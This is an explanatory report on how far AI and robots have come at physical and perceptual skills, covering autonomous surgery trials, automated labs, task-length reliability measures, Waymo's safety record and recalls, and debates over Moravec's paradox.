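| Results come late and have several possible causes | A cancer returns two years after the operation | An indisputable score |

### What approved surgical robots do by themselves

Most robotic surgery involves no autonomy. With the da Vinci, the most widely used system, a surgeon controls every movement of the instruments from a console. Surgeons carried out about 3.15 million operations this way in 2025.

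*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) sorts the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023 into five levels. The table combines these counts with the definitions of the levels in *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
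| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Plans a task for the particular patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs a complete procedure with minimal human help | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates with no human involved | 0 |

The three robots at level 3 are specialised. One mills bone to fit a knee or hip implant while the surgeon watches, another positions the needle guide for a prostate biopsy, and the third harvests hair follicles for transplants. At level 2, the AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, following a map the surgeon has approved. In every case the surgeon decides beforehand what the robot should do.

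Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put bone milling at level 4, along with the lasers that reshape the cornea. They also argue that heart pacemakers are effectively at level 5, since pacemakers sense, decide and act for years with no doctor involved. They agree with Lee and colleagues about what the bone-milling robot does and disagree only about which level to assign it.

It is more useful to ask how much the machine has to work out during the operation. Bone keeps its shape between the scan and the surgery, so once the robot has located the bone, a plan made from the scan stays accurate and the robot has a nearly exact description of the bone's shape and position. Similarly, in laser eye surgery, the surgeon docks the eye to the laser to hold it still before cutting starts.

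Robots can clear a planned volume of soft tissue autonomously. According to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), autonomous surgery began in 1991 with PROBOT, a robot that removed prostate tissue. Most abdominal surgery is harder because it requires finding, holding and separating structures that move when the robot touches them.

### Eight gallbladders at Johns Hopkins

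The best-known attempt at such work is SRT-H, a system from Johns Hopkins University and its partners. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that the system completed its part of a gallbladder removal on all eight pig organs in the test, none of which it had seen in training.

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to close off and cut two tubes, the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies blood. SRT-H grasps the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on the first tube and cuts it, then does the same to the second. The instrument returns to its starting position after each clip or cut. Counting these returns, the procedure has 17 steps.

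*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, steered a da Vinci robot through more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig organs, producing about 20 hours of recordings. That is roughly 540 demonstrations per organ, although each tube can be cut only once. To repeat the tasks, they used clips that did not latch and stopped the scissors before they closed. Only the last repetition of each task used a real clip or made a real cut, so almost all the demonstrations leave out the irreversible step. With two tubes per organ, the whole collection can contain only about 68 real cuts.

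More than 5,000 of the demonstrations began with a mistake, such as a badly placed instrument, and showed how to recover. These examples mattered because SRT-H made mistakes too. Videos on the project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), show the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once before SRT-H corrects the error.

The system divides the work between two neural networks. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains how they interact:

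1. Every three seconds, the planning network looks at the five latest images from the endoscope (the camera inside the body). It names the next step in words, such as "place second clip on left tube".
2. It also decides whether something has gone wrong. If so, it gives a correction instead, such as "move right arm to the right".
3. The movement network takes whichever instruction applies, along with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the instruments, and produces about two seconds of motion.

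According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the planner chose the right next step 97% of the time and recognised whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It picked the right correction only 70% of the time, but it could look again three seconds later and try another.

Eight successes out of eight is a small sample, and a standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 68% to 100%. The individual steps give stronger evidence, since the robot completed 136 in a row. If each step had an independent 2% chance of failing permanently, the robot would complete all 136 only about 6% of the time. So its reliability per step, after corrections, was probably above 98% under these conditions.

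But the conditions were much easier than in an operation. The organs were not in a living animal, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. In the procedure Hansen and colleagues describe, people had already cleared away the tissue around the two tubes, which is a delicate part of the operation. A third robot arm held the organ still, and a clamp kept bile from leaking. The team also excluded about 10% of organs for unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct, though a surgeon can't turn patients away for that reason. During the test, people loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a nurse would. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

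SRT-H only clipped and cut the gallbladders' tubes, although Courthouse News' *Robot at Johns Hopkins performs first autonomous surgery* (2025) describes the result as the removal of eight gallbladders. This wasn't the first autonomous surgery either. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that an earlier Johns Hopkins robot, STAR, had sewn together sections of bowel in four live pigs, with more consistent stitches than expert surgeons. Unlike SRT-H, however, STAR needed specially marked tissue.

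### Operations on live animals

In September 2026, Yee, Oh and colleagues reported in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* that a two-armed robot using a learned policy had removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits, cutting with an electric current. The team is based in Seoul, where several members work at the company Rosota.

The team collected training data without a robot. A surgeon operated on four other rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments fitted with small sensors that recorded each instrument's angle, depth and grip. This produced 849 demonstrations totaling 135 minutes. As at Johns Hopkins, nearly all of them did not include the real cut. The surgeon cut through each animal's appendix once, so the policy had four examples of the most important step.

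In the test, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, and pressed a key to indicate which of four phases the policy was in. In three of the four rabbits, the policy then completed the work, from reaching for the appendix to cutting it, in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safety limit on one arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy acted, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation with no visible abnormality.

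The team had wanted a neural network to recognise the phases from the camera image. Its labels matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among four phases. The policy could carry out the movements in live tissue but could not detect how far the operation had got, so perception was the weaker part in this case. This doesn't seem to be a general limit. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports that a system followed the surgeon's progress well enough to guide the camera through complete operations on live soft tissue, and that it gave a consistently better view than a human assistant did. Guiding a camera doesn't require the machine to handle tissue.

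The rabbit study also shows why the lack of a score is a problem. Yee and colleagues compared 31 versions of their policy in a simulator, where they could count how often an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point. As training adjusted more of the image-processing network, the policy predicted the surgeon's movements better, but dangerous strain rose from 6% of simulated attempts to 69%. Anyone who chose the version that best imitated the surgeon would have picked one of the least safe.

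They did not rely on the simulator for training, because policies trained on simulated soft tissue often fail on real tissue. In 2025, however, a robot at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in live animals (CUHK, *The surgeon's third hand*, 2025). Yee and colleagues say the robot's policies were trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Training in simulation can therefore be enough for some short tasks, even in a living body.

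Mewburn Ellis' *No Hands on Deck* cites unconfirmed reports that a robot from Shanghai MicroPort MedBot operated on a live pig's abdomen in December 2025 without human intervention, but notes that no peer-reviewed paper on the operation had appeared.

Other new robots leave the surgeon in control. In *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), a senior surgeon steered humanoid robots from a console during two gallbladder removals on live pigs. A cataract robot that uses AI to identify tissues inside the eye has had its first human trial, also with a surgeon operating, according to ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*. *From the operating room to the cloud* notes that most of the evidence for AI systems that perform parts of an operation themselves still comes from preclinical studies.

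Removing a tumour is probably harder than anything these robots have done. The surgeon has to take out all of it while sparing healthy tissue, and the boundary is often invisible from the surface. A scan shows where the tumour was before the operation, but each cut changes the shape of the organ and may hide the tumour's edge. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* counts only three earlier studies in which a robot removed a whole tumour autonomously. The first, from 2016, used rubber tumours and silicone flesh.

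### Automated laboratories

Cells in a dish are easier to work with than patients. A laboratory can prepare thousands of nearly identical samples and throw away the failures, which is somewhat like resetting a game. It can also use standard containers. Laboratory robots mostly move liquids between plastic plates with a fixed grid of wells, so the position of each well is known in advance.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced an experiment in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing a protein and Ginkgo's automated laboratory made and measured them. The model then used the results to design the next batch. The companies say they tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of producing the protein by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials.

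The task was much like a game in that each attempt was cheap, thousands could run at once, and the amount of protein gave a clear score. It also used protein-making machinery extracted from cells, rather than living cells that someone had to keep healthy. The result is therefore weak evidence about laboratory work in which a person has to judge whether a culture looks right or handle a delicate sample. General models still have trouble with simpler handling, such as keeping hold of a calibration weight.

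### Can a language model teach laboratory skills?

Language models outperform experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models also help beginners in a real laboratory, because the same skills could help someone misuse biology.

In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks using either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the main measure was how many people completed the core series. Four people (5.2%) did so in the language-model group and five (6.6%) in the internet group. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells,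 where 69% of the language-model group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, but even that could have been due to chance.

Nearly everyone in both groups fell short despite having plenty of written advice, which is consistent with the novices lacking a hand skill that text can't convey. But the trial doesn't isolate hand skill. The novices may have asked the models the wrong questions, failed to follow good answers, or run out of time. The internet alone may also have supplied most of what the models knew, including videos of the techniques. And because so few people finished in either group, the trial could have missed a real benefit from the models.

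The study would have been more informative with a third group of novices who had an experienced scientist beside them. If they did much better when the scientist could only talk, the problem would have been getting the right advice at the right moment. If they improved only after the scientist guided their hands, that would be much better evidence for a skill that words don't convey. The study also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones might give better advice, especially if they could watch the work through a camera.

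### Do slow experiments limit what intelligence can achieve?

Even a machine with perfect dexterity would have to wait for cells to grow. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this point as part of a broader argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps with a task when other things limit it. He lists five such limits: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the complexity of some systems, constraints imposed by people, and the laws of physics.

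Most of these limits apply to biology. Experiments on cells and animals take a minimum amount of time, and many have to happen in sequence because each depends on the last. Living systems are so complex that it is hard to predict how changing one part will affect the rest. Amodei still expects powerful AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, and predicts that it could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10. Because of the limits, he expects a speed-up of about ten times rather than a thousand.

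A simple formula shows what is at stake. If a project needs *n* experiments in sequence, and each takes a time *d* to design and *e* to run, the total is

T = n(d + e)

Suppose a project needs 20 experiments, run one after another, and each takes two weeks to design and six weeks for the cells to grow, for a total of 160 weeks. A machine that designed each experiment instantly would cut the total to 120 weeks, saving only a quarter of the time. If its predictions also made 16 of the experiments unnecessary, the project would take 24 weeks. The main reply to Amodei is that a more intelligent system would mostly reduce *n*, the number of experiments.

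A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* makes a related objection. Amodei seems to assume that for 5 to 10 years AI systems will be only a little smarter than the best humans, though far faster and more numerous, but much smarter systems might need far fewer experiments. Amodei argues in a footnote that AI will help build better AI, but that the same diminishing returns will make the effect smaller than people imagine. This doesn't settle much, because the two disagree about how quickly the returns diminish.

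The best support for the reply comes from antibody design. Antibodies are proteins that attach to a particular target, and many drugs are antibodies. Researchers often have to screen thousands or millions of candidates to find one that works. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that its Chai-2 model had designed antibodies for 52 targets. The company tested at most 20 designs per target, and for half the targets at least one design attached. About 16% of all the designs attached, compared with typically less than 0.1% for earlier computational methods. At those rates, researchers would need about six tests on average to find one success, instead of more than a thousand.

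In the rabbit study, a smaller example, Yee and colleagues compared 31 policies in a simulator so that they did not have to try each one on an animal. The simulator was not accurate enough to replace the animals, but it could rule out most of the bad options. In the Ginkgo experiment, by contrast, GPT-5 made progress by running a very large number of cheap tests in parallel, not by predicting the answer.

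AI prediction seems to shorten the early search for a drug much more than the trials needed to prove that it works. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company says it took about 18 months to reach a candidate drug. The first volunteer received it in 2021, and in 2025 a journal published the results of a trial that treated 71 patients for 12 weeks. The results were encouraging, but the drug still needed larger trials.

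So testing in people took at least twice as long as the part AI had shortened. The same holds for a surgical robot intended to remove tumours more completely. If success means the cancer doesn't return within five years, the trial will take more than five years unless regulators accept an earlier sign of success.

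## From one success to dependable work

Surgical robots need long trials partly because a failed operation does far more harm than a lost game. AlphaZero lost 6 of its 1,000 chess games against Stockfish but still clearly won the match. A hospital would stop using a robot that dropped 6 of every 1,000 patients it lifted.

Physical jobs also tend to be long chains of actions, each of which can go wrong. Suppose each action succeeds with probability *p*, the failures are independent of one another, and a single failure ruins the job. The chance of completing *n* actions is then

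pⁿ

Figure's dishwasher video from January 2026 shows a humanoid completing 61 actions in a row. The table applies the formula to a household that runs such a robot once a day.

| Success rate per action | Chance of completing all 61 | Failed runs in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 349 |
| 99% | 54% | 167 |
| 99.9% | 94% | 22 |
| 99.98% | 99% | 4 |

The video alone doesn't show which row the robot belongs in. A robot that gets each action right 95% of the time would need about 23 attempts on average to produce one perfect take. A film crew could record that many in a day, but the same robot would fail almost every time in a home.

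### Errors a robot can undo

In the formula, every slip is final, but a robot that drops a cup can often pick it up again. Suppose it slips in 5% of its actions, then notices and repairs 90% of those slips. Only 0.5% of its actions end in lasting failure, and its chance of finishing all 61 actions rises from 4% to 74%. Without recovery, engineers would have to make slips ten times rarer to get the same result. Thousands of the demonstrations used to train SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, began with a mistake, and these mattered because they showed how to recover.

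Recovery also means the actions are no longer independent. Once a cup has rolled under the table, the robot has to reach for it there, which may be harder than anything in the original job. Errors can also build on each other. For example, a crooked plate can leave less room in the rack for the next one.

Several failures can also have the same cause, such as poor light. A robot might never fail in the 90% of kitchens that are well lit, but succeed at only 90% of its actions in the rest. It would then succeed at 99% of its actions on average and finish about 90% of dishwasher runs overall, far more than the 54% that the formula predicts. But in a poorly lit kitchen, it would finish only about one run in 600.

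A robot can recover from a mistake only if the mistake is reversible and the robot notices it. It can usually notice that it has dropped a plastic cup and pick it up, but it can't undo a cut artery. The robot also has to survive its mistakes. Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine that robots with conventional motors break when they make a mistake. He pioneered springier electric motors that let legged robots absorb unexpected impacts.

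### How long a task can a machine be trusted with?

The research organisation METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At METR's average β of about 0.6, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8.

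If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour, the formula predicts that it will succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 12 minutes. This agrees with METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter than at 50%. At 99% success, the formula predicts a horizon of only 18 seconds, but that is a long extrapolation. Another formula, based on pⁿ, which METR credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, predicts 52 seconds. On either estimate, when failure is serious enough to require 99% reliability, the model can be trusted only with tasks of less than a minute.

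METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure beyond software. METR took nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and measured or estimated human times, then worked out which horizons would produce those scores. It ran almost no new experiments. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed that β was 0.6.

Models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, mathematics and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. On OSWorld, the benchmark that supplies images of the screen, people completed about 73% of tasks in a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems of the time scored a little over 40%, according to Epoch AI. OSWorld's creators had found that inaccurate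 mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined. General models have similar difficulty with exact positions in medical scans. But computer-use horizons were also short on WebArena, where models received the page's underlying structure instead of a picture, so METR doubts that poor clicking fully explains the gap.

Driving improved much more slowly. METR used a different method for driving because the average time between failures is already a good measure of a driving system. It found that this time doubled about every 20 months for Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which a person has to supervise. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with just over one year if the doubling time is four months. One possible reason for the slower progress is that failures become rarer as the system improves, so engineers need more driving to find each one.

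METR warns that individual benchmark results are noisy. Real tasks are probably harder than benchmarks, and a task's length doesn't always predict its difficulty. For example, models correctly answered well over half of the questions about hour-long videos, only slightly worse than they did on short ones. The driving result comes from a single company's product, and the comparison gives no horizon for handling objects. In September 2026, METR still cited these results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and said it expected horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. The comparison is decent evidence that software horizons don't carry over to other kinds of work, but weak evidence about how quickly physical skills improve.

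### Driving, the longest test

In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University called Navlab 5 steered itself for about 98% of a 2,850-mile trip across the United States, while people worked the pedals. A person had to steer the other 50 miles or so, which meant staying alert the whole way. In 2004 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the desert, and none got further than about 7 miles. The next year, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course.

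Google started its self-driving project in 2009. The project, now called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Getting from steering 98% of a long trip to carrying passengers without a driver in one city took 25 years.

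Waymo has grown quickly since then. It reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a human driver (Waymo, 2023). By June 2026, its driverless total had reached 271.3 million miles, according to the company. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by September. The company says it provides more than half a million rides a week.

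Human drivers set a high standard. Waymo's benchmark for them, adjusted for unreported crashes, is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is one crash in about 48 million seconds of driving. If we treat each second as an action in the formula, a person succeeds at 99.999998% of them.

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark, and 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death. Its researchers carried out the latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo says the study found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

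The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS. It uses the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, and counts only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers.

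Empty cars make Waymo's injury figures harder to interpret. Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so many crashes could involve no passenger who might be injured. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared fairly serious crashes of driverless and human-driven cars. A smaller share of the driverless crashes injured someone, and empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of that difference. But empty cars can't explain the drop in injuries to pedestrians, so Waymo's advantage is probably real, though its overall reduction in injuries is probably somewhat smaller than 82%.

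In Jang's preprint, for every 100 serious rear-end crashes in which another vehicle ran into a driverless car, there were about 12 in which the driverless car ran into the vehicle ahead. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. A car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it, which may be why Waymo's rear-end injury crashes have fallen by only 48%.

Deaths are too rare to settle the comparison. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so even a company whose cars had never been in a fatal crash would need about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, notes in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of its miles were driven by versions that no longer exist.

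### Maps, sensors and chosen cities

Waymo drives only in places it has prepared for. Its cars use detailed maps made in advance, so their sensors mostly have to find what is moving and what has changed. That is much closer to a clean state than a human driver gets in an unfamiliar town. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, the newest version has 13 cameras, 4 lidars (which measure distance with lasers), 6 radars, and microphones that pick up sirens.

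Waymo also chose where to start, and about 89% of its driverless miles come from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, where snow is rare. Its Denver service opened only in September 2026, so the published crash record includes no winter there. The human benchmarks also exclude freeway trips, which Waymo began offering to passengers in California only in November 2025.

When a car can't interpret a situation, it can request help from remote staff. They advise the car but don't steer it, so Waymo counts these miles as driverless. Reimer objects to calling this autonomous driving because of the "human components behind the scenes". The crash rates reflect the cars and staff together, so they don't show how reliable the cars would be alone.

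### What went wrong in 2026

Most of Waymo's recent problems involve a road that differs from the map, or a temporary instruction that overrides the usual rules. In April, an empty car detected flooding on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo issued a recall, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update. In May it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather (SFist, 2026).

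Errors around roadworks have been harder to fix. Waymo paused freeway trips in May after cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,900 vehicles in June, and began returning to freeways in late July. From 1 October its cars entered closed freeway lanes another 11 times, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three of these entries came just after Waymo had changed its cars' operating area to avoid such closures.

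On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The state also cited a car that had tried to get around police vehicles deliberately slowing traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes.

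A second recall concerned police officers directing traffic. In one case, a car followed an officer's directions, then something briefly blocked its view of the officer and a collision occurred, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was still there. Federal investigators are also examining why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after an update meant to prevent it. They are also looking into how one of the cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

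Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so these errors are not independent. When one person misreads a row of cones, other drivers do not become more likely to misread it, but a mistake in Waymo's software can recur in thousands of cars. An update that works can also correct the mistake in all of them at once.

Freeways make recovery harder too. A self-driving car that can't handle a situation on a city street can usually stop and wait for advice, but stopping in a fast lane is dangerous. Infobae notes that remote help may not be enough when conditions change suddenly at high speed.

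Waymo's record shows that machines can perform a perceptual and bodily skill, driving on prepared city streets, as reliably as people and probably more reliably. It also suggests that this takes a lot of preparation. No system can yet drive everywhere a person can. Driving is also an easy case in one respect, because a car has few controls and should touch only the road, while a robot that handles objects has to make contact with them constantly.

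### Humanoids in factories and homes

According to Market Business News, Figure 02, an earlier model of Figure's robot, moved more than 90,000 parts in roughly 1,250 hours of work at the BMW plant in 2025. That is about 72 parts an hour. This is much better evidence of dependable work than a four-minute video, although the totals don't include the number of failures. At that pace, a robot with a 99% success rate would fail about every 83 minutes, and one with a 99.9% success rate would fail about every 14 hours.

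BMW also adapted the factory, adding safety barriers and partitions and improving its 5G coverage. Barriers make it less likely that someone is standing nearby when a robot drops a part or falls over, though they don't make those failures less likely. A robot in a family kitchen would lack this protection because the room can't be divided up in the same way.

Stairs and doors are a good test of whether a humanoid can manage without such preparation. In 2026 Quanta Magazine asked two roboticists whether the robots they knew best could handle any staircase or doorway. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit. Kuindersma said of Boston Dynamics' Atlas, "I don't think it's totally solved." Both robots can probably manage a particular staircase or door. But doors differ in their handles, weight and how hard they swing back, and a robot can detect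 some of this only once it starts to push.

The company 1X is selling a humanoid robot called NEO for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first American deliveries planned for 2026. It says NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores. This lets the company sell a robot before it is reliable, but someone has to pay the expert. If robots need help 5% of the time, one person can look after at most 20 of them, and if they need it half the time, only two. Remote supervision also means that a stranger may see inside the owner's home through the robot's cameras.

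Remote help costs far less per job when it is rarely needed, so reliability affects the price of household robots as well as their safety. Figure's Helix 2.5 succeeded 56% of the time in unfamiliar homes. An owner whose robot succeeded at that rate would have to check every job and finish or redo nearly half of them. For a task as short as folding a towel, that could easily take longer than doing it by hand.

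## Which skills will fall last, and when

A robot that leaves nearly half its chores unfinished is much worse at housework than a chess program is at chess. Many people conclude that machines will acquire perceptual and manual skills last, and they usually argue from evolution.

### Old skills and new ones

In a passage of *Mind Children* that AI as Normal Technology reprints, Moravec credited the sensory and motor parts of the brain with a billion years of experience, and abstract thought with "perhaps less than 100 thousand years". On those figures, natural selection has had at least 10,000 times as long to improve seeing and moving as to improve reasoning. He inferred that people are so good at perception and movement that they make them look easy, but are still clumsy at reasoning. Since a skilled performance is harder to match than a clumsy one, machines should catch up with human reasoning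 first and with human perception and movement last.

A billion years is a high estimate, since the oldest known animals lived about 600 million years ago, but a ratio of 6,000 would support the argument just as well.

The inference from a skill's age to its difficulty is weaker. Four-legged animals have walked for more than 300 million years, while grasping hands like ours go back only to the early primates, some 60 million years ago. If older skills were always harder to copy, robots should have mastered their hands before their legs. But a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in 2026, while robot hands still lag far behind. Muscle is older than both walking and grasping, yet electric motors produce at least ten times as much power per kilogram.

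### A genome too small to hold the brain

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, thinks Moravec was partly right but that his argument needs another condition (*Moravec's paradox and its implications*, 2024). Erdil points out that basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He thinks this is because being good at communicating gives an animal little advantage if the rest of its species is bad at it. On his account, natural selection refines a skill only if the skill is old and also matters a great deal for survival and reproduction, and seeing and moving meet both conditions.

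Erdil also asks what evolution could have refined. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which he gives as 400 megabytes (MB). That figure seems too low, and is close to what one bit per pair would give. Each base pair is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 MB.

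The correction doesn't change Erdil's conclusion, because the synapses would still hold about 130,000 times as much information as the genome. Evolution can't have written a person's skills into the genome connection by connection. Erdil concludes that evolution worked more like an engineer who designs a neural network and its training method, then leaves the network to learn during its lifetime.

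This claim may be too strong for movement. A foal can walk within hours of birth, so its genes must supply a good part of the skill, probably through compact rules that generate many neural connections at once. Erdil allows for inborn instincts, and his account fits human babies better, since they take about a year to walk.

He then compares the brain with current AI systems on computing, data and algorithms, the three things he thinks determine performance. The brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, about as many as a single high-end AI chip. A 30-year-old has lived for roughly a billion seconds, so the brain's total "training" comes to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. The largest AI systems use at least as much computing and far more data. If they still do worse than people at something, the brain must have a better learning method for it, and evolution is most likely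 to have found one for old and valuable skills.

Machines should therefore master a skill sooner if evolution has done little to refine it, or if they can train on much more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

Erdil suggests a way to tell which skills evolution has refined, even without knowing their history. Natural selection tends to remove differences between individuals, so people should be about equally good at a skill it has acted on for long enough. He wouldn't expect anyone's metabolism to be ten times as efficient as someone else's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. People judge a task to be easy when nearly everyone does it well, which would explain why the paradox surprises them. By the same reasoning, the bigger the gap between an average person and the best after equal training, the sooner machines should take over the task.

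This rule is hard to apply because the size of the gap depends on how someone measures it. A professional table tennis player might hit the ball only moderately harder than a keen amateur, yet win every match. The gap between them looks small if measured by ball speed but enormous if measured by matches won. Erdil calls the rule one signal among many and says it doesn't always work well, which seems about right.

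### Is reasoning really the easy part?

Arvind Narayanan accepts neither the paradox nor the evolutionary explanation for it. He argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. This objection also applies to Erdil, who chose his own examples. Narayanan also disputes that reasoning is easy for machines, the half of the paradox that people seldom question.

Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, from the early 1970s, which used explicit rules to work out how to stack blocks. Narayanan says that such programs succeed only in narrow, closed domains like chess, where someone can state all the rules, and go wrong quickly elsewhere. Reasoning about a legal case or a research problem takes common sense, which the paradox's supporters list as hard. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, but an ability that rests on everything animal brains learned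 earlier. Moravec also said that reasoning works only because older knowledge supports it.

Narayanan guesses that the limits have nothing to do with biology. A chess program can play millions of games and get a clear result from each at once, but there is no quick and accurate way to judge the millions of legal arguments a program could write. Medical reasoning may be limited simply by current medical knowledge.

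Narayanan also warns that the paradox now gives "false comfort" about robots, because a breakthrough could come at any time. The sudden advance in computer vision around 2012 supports him. People used to cite vision as proof of the paradox, but it stopped being an example within a few years, even though vision had evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

The two explanations often predict the same order, because most of the new skills that people tried to automate early, such as chess, also had clear scores and were easy to practice. Their predictions differ for skills that don't fit this pattern.

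| | Cheap practice or data, and a clear score | Costly practice or data, or no clear score |
|---|---|---|
| Old skills | Recognising objects in photographs, running on a road | Handling unfamiliar objects by touch |
| New skills | Chess, mathematics with checkable proofs, much of programming | Running a company, arguing a legal case |

Machines have done well at all the skills in the left-hand column, both old and new. This suggests that the conditions for practice matter more than a skill's age, though age may still have some effect. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, and no robot beat the human half-marathon record until 29 years later. Engineers also had to train image-recognition systems on vastly more labelled photographs than any child needs. Erdil's version is consistent with all this, because he treats data as a second factor that can make up for a worse learning method.

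### Erdil's order after two years

In December 2024, Erdil expected machines to take over software engineering, the abstract parts of mathematics and science, art that needs no manual skill, and substantial parts of senior management first. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate. He didn't extend this to every in-person job, since teachers and pharmacists, for instance, don't need complex perception or movement.

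Mathematics has gone as he predicted. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a collection of mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The company warned that results without machine-checked proofs might contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many of the papers have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check gives mathematics something like the indisputable score of a board game, so this success fits Narayanan's account as well as Erdil's.

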